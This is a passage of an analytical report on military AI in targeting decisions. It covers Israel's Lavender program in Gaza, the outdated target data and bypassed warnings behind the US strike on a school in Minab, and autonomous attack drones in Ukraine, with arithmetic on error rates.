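A 10 per cent error rate on 37,000 names means 3,700 people wrongly marked. At 20 seconds each, checking every name takes about 206 hours, or roughly five weeks' work for one person. Ten minutes per name, which is thirty times as long but still not long for a decision to kill someone, would have taken about 6,200 hours. A hundred analysts working ten hours a day could have finished in just over six days, and an army of Israel's size could probably have found them.

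The figure of 3,700 counts people marked, not people killed, and the army has not disclosed how many of the 37,000 it attacked. According to Abraham, the error rate came from a manual check of several hundred names about two weeks into the war. The check measured affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government and employed police officers and civil defence workers. An affiliated person may well be a civilian, so the share of marked people whom the army could not lawfully attack may have been higher than 10 per cent.

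The program may still have looked very accurate to its developers, since 3,700 errors among Gaza's roughly 2.2 million people would be one for every 600 residents. But a tenth of the names on the list would be wrong, because there were so many more civilians than militants. The Patriot had a similar problem. It rarely misjudged an aircraft, but there were so few real missiles in the sky that these rare errors could make up a large share of the missiles it reported.

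Both accounts could be partly true, because the army describes its rules and the officers describe what they did under pressure in the first weeks. An analyst who glances at a file for 20 seconds can record that he has reviewed it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify such claims unless the army opens its systems. Still, six people with direct experience gave specific descriptions, and the army has answered mostly by explaining what its procedures require.

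### What later inquiries added

The best independent support concerns civilian deaths. In December 2024 the New York Times published an inquiry based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped select or vet targets (Country News, *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*). According to a Reuters summary in Dawn, the army authorised mid-ranking officers immediately after 7 October to order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. It also removed a limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger each day. The army acknowledged its rules had changed but said its forces had consistently followed the law.

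This largely supports Abraham's account of permissive rules, but not his figures of 20 seconds and 10 per cent. A Washington Post inquiry, which The Jerusalem Post summarised, found that senior Israeli officers had themselves debated whether these programs' recommendations received enough scrutiny, and whether the focus on AI had weakened the army's intelligence work.

In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released a documentary, NAZA, named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. They interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, and describe their findings in +972 Magazine's *'NAZA'* (2026). Before strikes, the soldiers had calculated how many civilians were likely to die in each house, and in many cases the intended target turned out not to be there. Israel condemned the film before almost anyone had seen it, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral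 Damage*. The film is weaker confirmation of the 2024 report than 24 interviews would suggest, because Abraham worked on both and had already published some of the testimony.

An officer in the film recalls hundreds of cases in which he knew a family was in the house, with a television on or a baby crying, and cleared the bombing anyway. He knew what the strikes would do, so too much trust in a program does not explain his decisions. He explained that "the objective is to destroy". The directors conclude that Israel killed civilians deliberately, and they cite a UN commission and human rights groups that have called the campaign a genocide, a charge Israel rejects. They also found virtually no one who refused to take part. Section one described human refusal as an unreliable safeguard, and in Gaza it seems to have hardly worked at all, although many people were involved in each strike.

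Legal scholars have mostly worked from the same journalism. Woodcock and Rehak argued in a June 2026 paper that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law of war. Readers can assess their legal argument without access to the program, but its factual premises depend on what officers told reporters. Important facts remain unknown, including the threshold scores, the training data, and the number of people who died because the program marked the wrong person.

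Courts and prosecutors have not provided the missing accountability. The Israeli army announced its first criminal investigations into troop conduct in the Gaza war only in August 2026 (Frankel and Magdy, 2026, *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab*). The investigations focus on the killings of a five-year-old girl and her family, and of 15 paramedics, rather than on the target lists.

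### The program's errors and the army's choices

Even if every name on Lavender's list had belonged to a fighter, the rules that the officers described would have allowed a strike on a junior fighter at home that commanders expected to kill 15 or 20 of his relatives and neighbours. With a 10 per cent error rate, ten strikes would on average target one wrong man. Under the same rules, the army would have considered those ten strikes lawful even if they killed as many as 150 or 200 other civilians. Most strikes presumably killed fewer, but the comparison suggests that the casualty rules could do much more harm than the program's errors.

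People made several other choices that determined who died. They decided which known militants the program should learn from, and how closely someone had to resemble them to be listed. Lowering that threshold makes the list longer and less accurate. They also chose to attack men at home rather than at military sites, because the men were easier to find at home. "The system is built to look for them in these situations," one officer told Abraham.

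Some errors came from the technology. A pattern in phone data cannot establish that someone fights for Hamas, and a phone does not reliably show who is using it or where that person is. Human Rights Watch points out that people in a war may change numbers or devices, and that phone-mast data gives only an approximate location. A program that relies on this data can therefore mark the wrong person, or direct a strike at a house that the intended target has left. Commanders could have reduced the second danger by confirming who was inside before each strike.

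Ben Daniel thinks this division understates the software's role, because the software made the scale of the bombing possible. About 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. Sariel had complained of this "human bottleneck" in his book. In Ben Daniel's view, AI removed the shortage and made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions.

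He is probably right about speed. Israeli officers have said that the tools let them produce targets much faster, and Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* reported that officers told the Guardian their superiors constantly shouted at them to bring more. It is less clear that the bombing depended on AI. In the same cabinet exchange, Netanyahu said that he did not care about targets and told the army to bring down buildings. A government with that attitude might have bombed as heavily with worse target lists or none, though its officers and lawyers might have objected more.

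Under the narrow military definition, Gaza is mostly not a case of loss of control, because the programs did roughly what commanders wanted and commanders could have stopped using them at any time. It is relevant to this report because a human-machine system caused enormous harm while people formally approved every strike.

### Experiments on trusting the machine

One of Abraham's sources said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Psychologists and political scientists have tried to measure how easily people fall into that role.

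Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, having registered their hypotheses before collecting data. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew most. Answers also varied with the difficulty of the task and with how competent the researchers had made the adviser sound.

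In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues showed participants a rapid series of aerial images labelled as enemies or civilians. Participants then decided from memory whether to fire on the target in one of the images. A robot agreed or disagreed with their choice at random, and they could change it. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than chance.

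Neither experiment reproduces the work of an Israeli intelligence officer. The participants were ordinary members of the public, and nobody died if they were wrong. Trained officers might do better because they know the subject and can look at other intelligence, or worse because they see hundreds of names a day from a program that is usually right and their superiors are demanding more. Hawley's decades of work on Patriot crews, described above, suggest that training does not remove the problem if it teaches people to trust the system.

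*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Army's handling of Patriot with the US Navy's handling of Aegis and argues that doctrine and training can strengthen or weaken automation bias. Horowitz (2026) expects that the bias may become less likely as armed forces gain knowledge and experience of AI. That is plausible if experience includes finding out about mistakes. Patriot crews eventually learned which aircraft they had hit, but an Israeli officer who approves a strike on a house in Gaza may never learn who the dead man was. If the Israeli army counts him as a militant because the program did, more experience will only make the officer more confident in the program.

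Another officer trusted the program more than he trusted a grieving soldier, since everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October. "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier," he said. Advocates of military AI would see the coldness as an advantage, because a program does not seek revenge. The worry is that the program also made the officer less reluctant, when his reluctance might have been useful.

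### Does a quick approval count as a precaution?

The law of war's duty of precautions requires the army to verify its targets, and merely having someone press a button does not satisfy it. The checking, including any done earlier, must give good grounds for believing that the person is a lawful target. The law does not prescribe how many seconds this should take, and it does not mention software.

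*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the use of such programs into three stages, with Lavender and "Where's Daddy?" as examples. The first is legal qualification, which establishes which kinds of people an army may attack. The second is classification, which establishes whether a given person belongs to one of those kinds. The third is identifying and locating that person. The division is useful because a check at one stage cannot correct an error at another. For instance, confirming that a man is at home does not show that he is a fighter.

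The 20-second check confirmed only that the target was male. An officer would notice if the program had marked a woman, perhaps because she was using her brother's phone, but not if it had marked a male baker whose phone habits resembled a fighter's. This is a weak test, and it reverses the Protocol's presumption of civilian status, because a man the program has marked stays on the list by default.

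The army could argue that 20 seconds is enough if analysts have already worked carefully on the file. That is true in principle, and the army's published procedures require such work, but Abraham's sources said that officers did not have to do it in those weeks. The army could also argue that what is "feasible" depends on circumstances. Israel was fighting tens of thousands of militants who hid among civilians, and a fighter it spared one day might attack its soldiers the next. This would justify haste against a man about to fire a rocket, but it is much less convincing for a junior member asleep at home, whom the army could watch for another day.

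A better argument for these tools is that they can improve verification when armies use them for that purpose. No analyst can read every intercepted message about a suspect, but a program can combine phone data, drone footage and informants' reports and flag conflicts between them. It could also show when each piece of information was last updated, or warn that a school has opened next door. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* describes the hope that such systems will reduce human error and civilian harm, but notes that reports from Gaza are hard to reconcile with that hope. RUSI similarly concludes that AI could refine targeting, but that the evidence suggests Israel used it more for speed than for accuracy.

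Even a tool meant to protect civilians depends on its data. The Israeli army used phone locations to estimate how many people had left each of 620 blocks in Gaza, and told journalists that the estimates informed what it could attack there and with which weapons. Human Rights Watch found data that the army had apparently published online by mistake, with population figures matching a ten-year-old census. Israel had also cut Gaza's electricity, so many people could not charge their phones. A block full of families with dead phones might look empty. (Old data matters again in the strike on the school in Minab, discussed below.)

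Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns that states may gradually come to accept a probability in place of a legal judgement. A score of 85 out of 100 can seem like a finding that someone is a combatant, although it only measures how closely the person resembles one. An officer needs to see why the score is high to disagree with it, and needs the time and authority to remove the name from the list.

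The army has not said in its public account how often its officers rejected a name. Publishing that figure could settle much of the argument. If about one name in ten was wrong and officers rejected one in a hundred, they caught at most a tenth of the errors. A high rejection rate would show that officers were making decisions, though not that they rejected the right people.

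## The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz. More than 150 people died, most of them children. A preliminary American inquiry found that US forces were responsible and that their target data still described the building as a military site, about ten years after it had stopped being one. The error was probably older than the software, unlike in Gaza, where a program produced the names of new targets and officers barely checked them. People now dispute whether software and speed made the error in Minab less likely to be caught.

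### What is known

The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been part of the base. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that teachers phoned parents to collect their children after hearing that bombs were falling on Tehran. Some parents had already collected their children when the missiles came, and others were waiting outside.

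Iran shut down the internet that day and kept most foreign journalists out, so counts of the dead differ. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, spent months matching names and identified 157 people, of whom 123 were children aged 13 or younger. It puts the total between 157 and 168. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156. Iranian officials at first said at least 175, and state media later reported 168 children and 14 adults. The Airwars range has the best support because the group has names for nearly all the deaths it counts.

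Video and missile fragments point to a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that US warships fire at coordinates chosen in advance. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. President Donald Trump nevertheless blamed Iran, and said as late as June that he did not think American forces had carried out the strike.

By then The New York Times (2026) had reported the preliminary finding that officers at US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had worked out the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which labelled the school building as a military target. Satellite images showed that the building had been fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, the watchtowers taken down, three public entrances opened, a sports field painted on the asphalt and the walls coloured blue and pink. The school also had a website, which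 Reuters documented in *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

Most of what follows about the causes comes from anonymous officials, whose accounts do not always match. In the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), one person said the building was listed as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area.

### The Maven Smart System

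American planners ran the campaign on the Maven Smart System, decision-support software made by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone footage for militant hideouts. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that the system now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems.

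A user selects a target on the screen, and Maven proposes options for which unit should strike it, with what munition and from which direction. The user picks one and sends it on. Since late 2024 the system has also included Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, whose dispute with the Pentagon is described below. Commanders can use it to rank missile batteries by importance, for example, and to update the ranking after each round of strikes.

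Accounts differ on the software's role in choosing targets. The Washington Post's sources said that Maven suggested targets in Iran, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Officials told The New York Times that Claude does not create targets directly but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. In both accounts, people must vet and approve each target. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

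American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor, and nearly 2,000 in the first four days, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026). The four-day total is an average of about one target every three minutes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have too little time to review the intelligence behind each target.

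That is a serious worry for targets found during the fighting, but it applies less to Minab. According to the provincial governor, the missiles hit the school about an hour after the war began, so whoever checked the target must have done so earlier. The United States had also chosen when to start the war. Fifty analysts working ten-hour days could have spent an hour on each of 1,000 targets in two days.

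Speed may also have mattered because a force that can strike 1,000 places in a day needs that many targets, and will go further down its old lists to find them. Planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, though it is not known whether the school was one of them. O'Connor reports that by July, Cooper was telling Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. In a slower campaign, a wrong entry for a minor naval compound might have stayed in the database for years without harming anyone.

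### How one wrong entry reached the missile

The entry was correct when someone first made it. After that, there were at least seven points at which somebody could have caught the mistake:

1. The DIA's target database gives every site a number and makes some agency responsible for keeping the entry current. For this site it was probably either the DIA or Central Command's own intelligence staff, a person familiar with the process told the Washington Post. Neither corrected the entry when the base gave up the building.
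2. In 2019 an analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital tool. That tool had no link to the target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an investigation by the Los Angeles Times. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry.
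3. The Pentagon keeps "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and places of worship. A current list might have stopped the strike, but these lists were out of date.
4. When a DIA entry is old, officers are expected to check it against satellite imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery used was seven years old. Even that should have been enough, because an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017.
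5. The software used to develop targets contained alerts telling users to verify old intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", sources told Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, because they were rushing to provide targets for the start of the war.
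6. Commanders can order an extra check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, called target vetting. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable to skip this on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone ordered it. Reviewers also normally look at each target in the last 24 to 48 hours, and can ask for image-analysis software to compare old and new pictures.
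7. Military lawyers review a target, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. A lawyer whose file describes a naval facility has little reason to object. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, the fullest legal analysis of the case, therefore sees a failure of the system more than of one person.

Several of the seven checks relied on the same database entry, so together they gave less protection than seven independent checks would have. When a lawyer and a general both read "naval facility" in that entry, neither review tests whether the entry is correct. Only information from outside that entry could have exposed the error, such as a recent photograph, the school's website or the analyst's note from 2019.

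There may have been one more chance to stop the attack after the first missile hit. Just Security describes three impacts, the second on a prayer room where the principal had moved the surviving children, and asks whether anyone reassessed the target between them. But the Associated Press could not establish how many munitions hit the school. A father who was waiting at the door told the Washington Post that two more blasts followed the first within five or ten seconds, which would have left no time to call off the later strikes.

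Armed forces made this kind of mistake long before they had AI. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The Central Intelligence Agency had supplied wrong data, based partly on old maps, and the military planners assumed the agency had verified the site. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin".

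### The cuts to civilian-harm staff

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme, described in section one, affected the third of these checks. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, said it had been working on the no-strike lists until Hegseth cut its staff. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the bombing was a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

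There is good evidence that the cuts happened, but weaker evidence that they caused this strike. Bryant also said that the lists were well known to be out of date when he worked there, before the cuts. The school's entry had already been wrong for at least six years when Congress ordered the centre's creation in 2022. A fully staffed centre might have found the school in time, but nobody can show that it would have.

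### An inquiry without a published report

The Pentagon appointed a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named, to investigate. The general submitted a report in April, and Central Command has held it since. A US official told Cohen that the delay was because the failures needed further examination, as they went back years and involved several layers of the military.

Analysts completed the first two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week, but by early July nobody had ordered the third, which normally follows a notable strike. In that stage, the DIA reviews all the available intelligence to work out what happened. The US official said the independent investigation replaced it. Cohen's other sources called the omission unprecedented, and one thought leaders wanted to avoid embarrassment. A similar DIA assessment the year before had contradicted Trump's claim that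 American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director was later fired.

Central Command gave only a handful of officers access to the interviews with those involved in the strike. Commanders who were still bombing Iran, perhaps using the same database, could not learn from the interviews.

Congress has asked for the report repeatedly. Some two dozen Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth and Cooper, and Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, said he expected a full account. Hegseth promised to release the report "when the appropriate time is right". *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that in October his advisers told staff this would not be before the midterm elections on 3 November. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not published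 the findings. No court martial, dismissal or other punishment is publicly known. By comparison, after a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and explained what had happened in less than a month.

### Human error or system error

Officials told The New York Times that ordinary human error, rather than new technology, probably caused the strike. Albergotti (2026) argues the same in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, based on interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the base was a "deliberate" target, meaning that people had selected it in advance from intelligence and photographs, probably for a list that goes back decades. The military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake,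 since a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

The first part of this argument is strong, because the wrong label described the site as it was before 2016 and Project Maven began only in 2017. The second part is more doubtful. A program that searched the web might have found the school, but one that relied on the DIA's database would have repeated the label. Just Security suggests that if Maven took in the old entry without checking it, it may have "laundered" the error by making it look like fresh analysis.

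Natali Gbele, a legal scholar at the University of Munich, argues in Völkerrechtsblog that separating human error from software is a mistake. Verifying a target involves collecting, classifying and reviewing information, and software shapes what people see at each stage. An officer who gets a ranked list with coordinates may assume that someone has already established what the buildings are. The automation-bias experiments discussed in connection with Gaza make this plausible. Gbele concludes that the duty to verify must cover the software as well as the target. Marta Bo, a researcher quoted in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), adds that planners choose which datasets such software uses and can have it flag old data. She argues that setting it up badly is already a failure of precautions.

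Gbele and Bo wrote before Cohen's sources described the bypassed warnings, which complicate the argument for both sides. If those sources are right, the software flagged the old data and people overrode the warnings, so too much trust in a machine was not the problem at that step. But they overrode the warnings to fill a very long list quickly, and they wanted such a list because they had a system that could act on it. On present evidence, AI probably did not create the error, but it remains unclear whether AI made people less likely to find it.

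The Pentagon's records could settle most of this. They should show whether a planner took the compound from an old list or Maven proposed it, and whether the officer who approved it could see how old the data was. It would also help to know how many of the first day's targets carried the same warning. If nearly all of them did, commanders had probably learned to ignore it, which would be a fault in the system's design as well as in their judgement. If only a few did, and commanders checked the others, whoever failed to check this one would bear much more of the blame.

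Human Rights Watch's *Iran* takes a position that does not depend on the answer. The duty of precautions applies whatever tools an attacker uses, and Sarah Yager, the group's Washington director, said the violation "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". The United States holds that a reasonable belief, formed in good faith, satisfies the duty of distinction. But even on that view the belief has to be reasonable, and it is hard to call it so when the building did not move, its conversion was visible in commercial satellite images and planners had years to look. Human Rights Watch wants the Pentagon to publish its findings and to discipline or prosecute those responsible. (Whether negligence of this kind can be a crime is discussed below.)

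Some targeting experts think more automation would help. A program could compare every entry with public maps and send anything odd to an analyst, which would cost little and might well have flagged the school. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely get such features because they rarely ask for them. He also warned that AI that merely copies existing procedures will make the old errors faster. The targeting software apparently already displayed warnings about old data, so another warning will help only if someone has to deal with it before the target can go forward.

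## Attack drones that chose their own targets in Ukraine

In Gaza and Minab, people approved each target, at least on paper. In Ukraine, both sides have launched drones that selected the final target themselves, when nobody could call them back. The press has described two such attacks in some detail. Around mid-2024, a Ukrainian unit sent ten small drones to the front line near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, where they attacked whatever their software picked. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone with no radio link to a pilot crashed beside a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The evidence for the Russian attack is much better, though nearly all of it comes from Ukrainian officials.

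### The test near Bakhmut

New Scientist made the Ukrainian test public on 10 June 2026. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center and spoke at a press event that Ukraine's embassy hosted in London. His company took no part in the test, according to *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), and he was not present when a Ukrainian unit carried it out, according to Glavnoe.in.ua's *No operator and no communication*. The story therefore depends on a second-hand account from one man, whose company sells drones. Kyiv has not confirmed it and probably never will, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

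Kokhanovskyy said the unit programmed ten four-rotor drones to fly three to five kilometres in about ten minutes. The drones then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched the area for targets, according to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*. The crew had no connection to the drones and received no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). The unit later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

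The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Nobody watched the attacks, and the pilots saw only bodies and a wrecked truck afterward, on a front line where artillery and other drones were also killing people. It is also unclear what happened to the rest of the ten. Several may have hit the same truck, and others may have crashed, missed, or attacked something that the pilots did not notice on the later flight. If one of them had killed a civilian, the unit might never have found out.

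The attack may still have been lawful. Enemy soldiers are lawful targets, and a commander with good reason to believe that only enemy soldiers were in a strip of front line could have applied the rule of distinction by choosing that area before launch. But his information would have been at least ten minutes old when the search began, and he could not have corrected it.

Press accounts differ on what Ukraine's own rules forbid. Small Wars Journal describes a ban on AI in the final stage of attacking any target. Dev.ua, relying on New Scientist's contacts in the defence industry, describes a ban that covers only attacks on enemy personnel. The narrower version is more plausible, because Ukrainian drones routinely use AI to stay locked on to a target a pilot has chosen, and the broader ban would forbid that. Neither account shows that the rule already applied in 2024, so it is unclear whether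 the test broke it.

Kokhanovskyy says the project went no further because of these restrictions, but one academic told New Scientist that the attack must have shown that armies fight better with people in the loop. Either explanation could be right, since there was only one test and little is known about its result. Ukrainian officials at the London event said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

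Nobody can establish that the soldiers were the first people killed by a fully autonomous weapon, as several headlines claimed. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that drones, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, a small loitering munition, had attacked retreating forces in Libya the year before. The panel wrote that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not state that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while selecting its own target, though newspapers widely reported this as the first autonomous killing. The manufacturer, STM, replied that the drone attacks only when an operator tells it to. Dev.ua also mentions reports from 2023 of Ukrainian drones that found and attacked vehicles by themselves. Those attacks may have killed people, since vehicles in a war zone are usually occupied.

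### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

The Molniya is a cheap Russian attack drone that looks like a model aeroplane. The one that exploded on 6 July killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Kramer reported in The New York Times that software had guided the drone without a pilot (*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, 2026). His sources were Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team that examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city.

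They had four main pieces of evidence, most of which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out in a summary of his article:

- **No antenna.** The drones carried cameras but had no antenna for sending pictures to a pilot or receiving commands.
- **No radio signal.** The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting. This fits the missing antennas, but a drone flying to preset coordinates can be just as silent.
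- **An Nvidia Jetson Orin module.** This is a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software on board. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were genuine. But the computer could also have served for navigation alone, since it held terrain images that the drone could compare with its camera's view to stay on course.
- **Readable code.** The Russians had not encrypted the module. Ukrainian officials said its code showed which kinds of objects the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

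The code is the only direct evidence of who picked the target, and the public has only the officials' description of it. Meduza also points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the Times article. The reporters saw two other drones, which had failed to explode. The conclusion that the drone in this attack was autonomous is therefore partly an inference from similar drones. The inference is reasonable because Ukraine had found the same combination of camera, minicomputer and missing antenna before 6 July and said that Russia had been testing such drones on the city since May. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told Kramer that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

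People probably chose the gas station and programmed the route. The software probably kept the drone on course and, near the station, was supposed to find a propane tank and steer into it. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the weapon "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

The drone failed to get round a building near the station, crashed into a wall and exploded without reaching a tank. On the evidence so far, the three victims died because of a navigation failure during an attack on a place where civilians buy fuel, not because the software misclassified them as a military target.

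The choice of a gas station as a target matters more than the crash, because if the drone had worked perfectly, it would have blown up propane tanks with customers nearby and perhaps killed more people. A gas station is a civilian object unless it serves a military purpose, such as fuelling army vehicles, and nobody has published evidence that this one did. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had aimed these drones at military recruitment centres and at gas-station pumps and tanks, and that the reason was unclear. Propane tanks have a simple, distinctive shape, which might make them convenient test targets, but that is a guess.

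Two of the three causes of failure described in section one appear here. The machine malfunctioned, and people gave it an instruction they should not have given. There is no sign of the third, a goal that training produced by accident. The Russian crew deliberately gave up the ability to correct the drone when they launched it without a receiver. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, expressed deep concern about the deaths, according to the OECD's *UN Raises Alarm Over AI-Powered Lethal Drones Causing Civilian Deaths in Ukraine* (2026).

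### How the software picks a target

The camera sends a stream of pictures to the onboard computer, where a neural network draws a box around each object it detects and gives it a label, such as "truck" or "person", and a confidence score. The developers decide which labels count as targets and how high the score must be. When an object meets both criteria, usually in several pictures in a row, the guidance software steers the drone towards it, keeping its box in the middle of the view, until the drone hits.

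Developers don't write rules for what a truck looks like, but show the network thousands of labelled images and adjust its internal numbers until it labels them correctly. This lets the network recognise trucks it has never seen, but nobody can fully predict what else it will label a truck. If most of the military trucks in the training images stood on muddy tracks, the network may have learned to rely partly on the mud. Snow, smoke or an odd camera angle can also cause errors, as can training in a simulator whose streets are tidier than real ones. The enemy can cause more errors with netting and plywood decoys.

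Better cameras and more images reduce these errors, but the labels are still not legal categories. The labels "propane tank" and "person" do not establish whether the tank is a military objective or the person is a combatant. Even a network that recognised every truck perfectly could not tell whether a truck was carrying shells or evacuating villagers.

Even good software can be wrong about most of the objects it flags if targets are rare. Suppose drones search an area with 1,000 objects, of which 10 are military. The software detects 95 per cent of the military objects and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. On average, it will flag 9.5 military objects and 19.8 of the other 990. If the drones attack everything the software flags, only about a third of their attacks (9.5 of 29.3) will be on military targets.

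The result depends heavily on the threshold and the place:

| | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 1,000 objects are military; the software detects 95% and wrongly flags 2% | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| Same area, stricter threshold: it detects 80% and wrongly flags 0.2% | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Original software, but 500 of the 1,000 objects are military | 475 | 10 | 98% |

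A developer who has tested the software only on images like those in the last row, where half show military objects, could truthfully report that 98 per cent of its targets were correct. An army that used it near a town would get results more like those in the first row. The same arithmetic applies to the Patriot's rare errors and the 3,700 people wrongly marked in Gaza. For 95 per cent of attacks to be correct in the first row's area, the software could wrongly flag only about one in 2,000 non-military objects, without missing any more targets than it does now.

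The example is simplified in ways that both overstate and understate the harm. Many wrong targets would be rocks, shadows or burnt-out cars, and hitting them would waste a drone without hurting anyone. But the errors would be correlated, because ten drones with the same software are likely to make the same mistake about the same tractor, while ten pilots might disagree about it.

Some experts told Kramer that armed forces should in future be required to put AI in their weapons, because shells and unguided bombs cannot detect what they are about to hit. A drone that is wrong two times in three might still do less harm than an artillery barrage over the same ground. The argument is weaker when the drone replaces a pilot with live video, who could circle, look again or turn away. But live video does not ensure that pilots spare civilians. In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian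 drone attacks on civilians around Kherson were crimes against humanity, and the pilots there could see whom they were attacking. Software that attacked only armoured vehicles would have been better than those pilots, provided that its users wanted to limit it to those targets.

### Surrendering and wounded soldiers

In 2023 a Russian soldier under attack from Ukrainian drones near Bakhmut gestured to the camera for mercy. The pilots held their fire and dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked to the Ukrainian lines. The ten quadcopters used in the same area a year later sent no video to anyone, so only the software could have responded to a soldier who made the same gestures.

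The laws of war forbid attacking people who have clearly surrendered or are helpless from wounds. A network that only labels someone "person" does not detect either condition. Developers could add labels such as "surrendering", but they would have few real images to train on, and the signs vary. A soldier might raise both hands, wave a shirt, or, if wounded, lift only one arm. A small, fast-moving camera may also capture him for only a second or two, partly hidden by a trench wall.

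Wounded soldiers are even harder to recognize, because from above a soldier lying still may be unconscious, dead, asleep, hiding or aiming a rifle. People judge this from context, such as blood, a dropped weapon or an explosion a moment earlier. A drone that has just arrived has no record of the explosion unless it was already filming or another drone passed the information on. In an attack by ten drones, the first could easily wound a soldier and the second then detect him only as a "person".

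A cautious rule, such as never attacking anyone who is lying down, would not work for long. Soldiers under fire lie down anyway, and they would soon learn that it made them safe. People can pretend to surrender to a human enemy too. The law makes it a crime to feign surrender in order to kill or capture, and it leaves the soldier on the spot to judge whether a surrender is genuine. A drone's designers have to make that judgement in advance, without seeing the soldiers involved.

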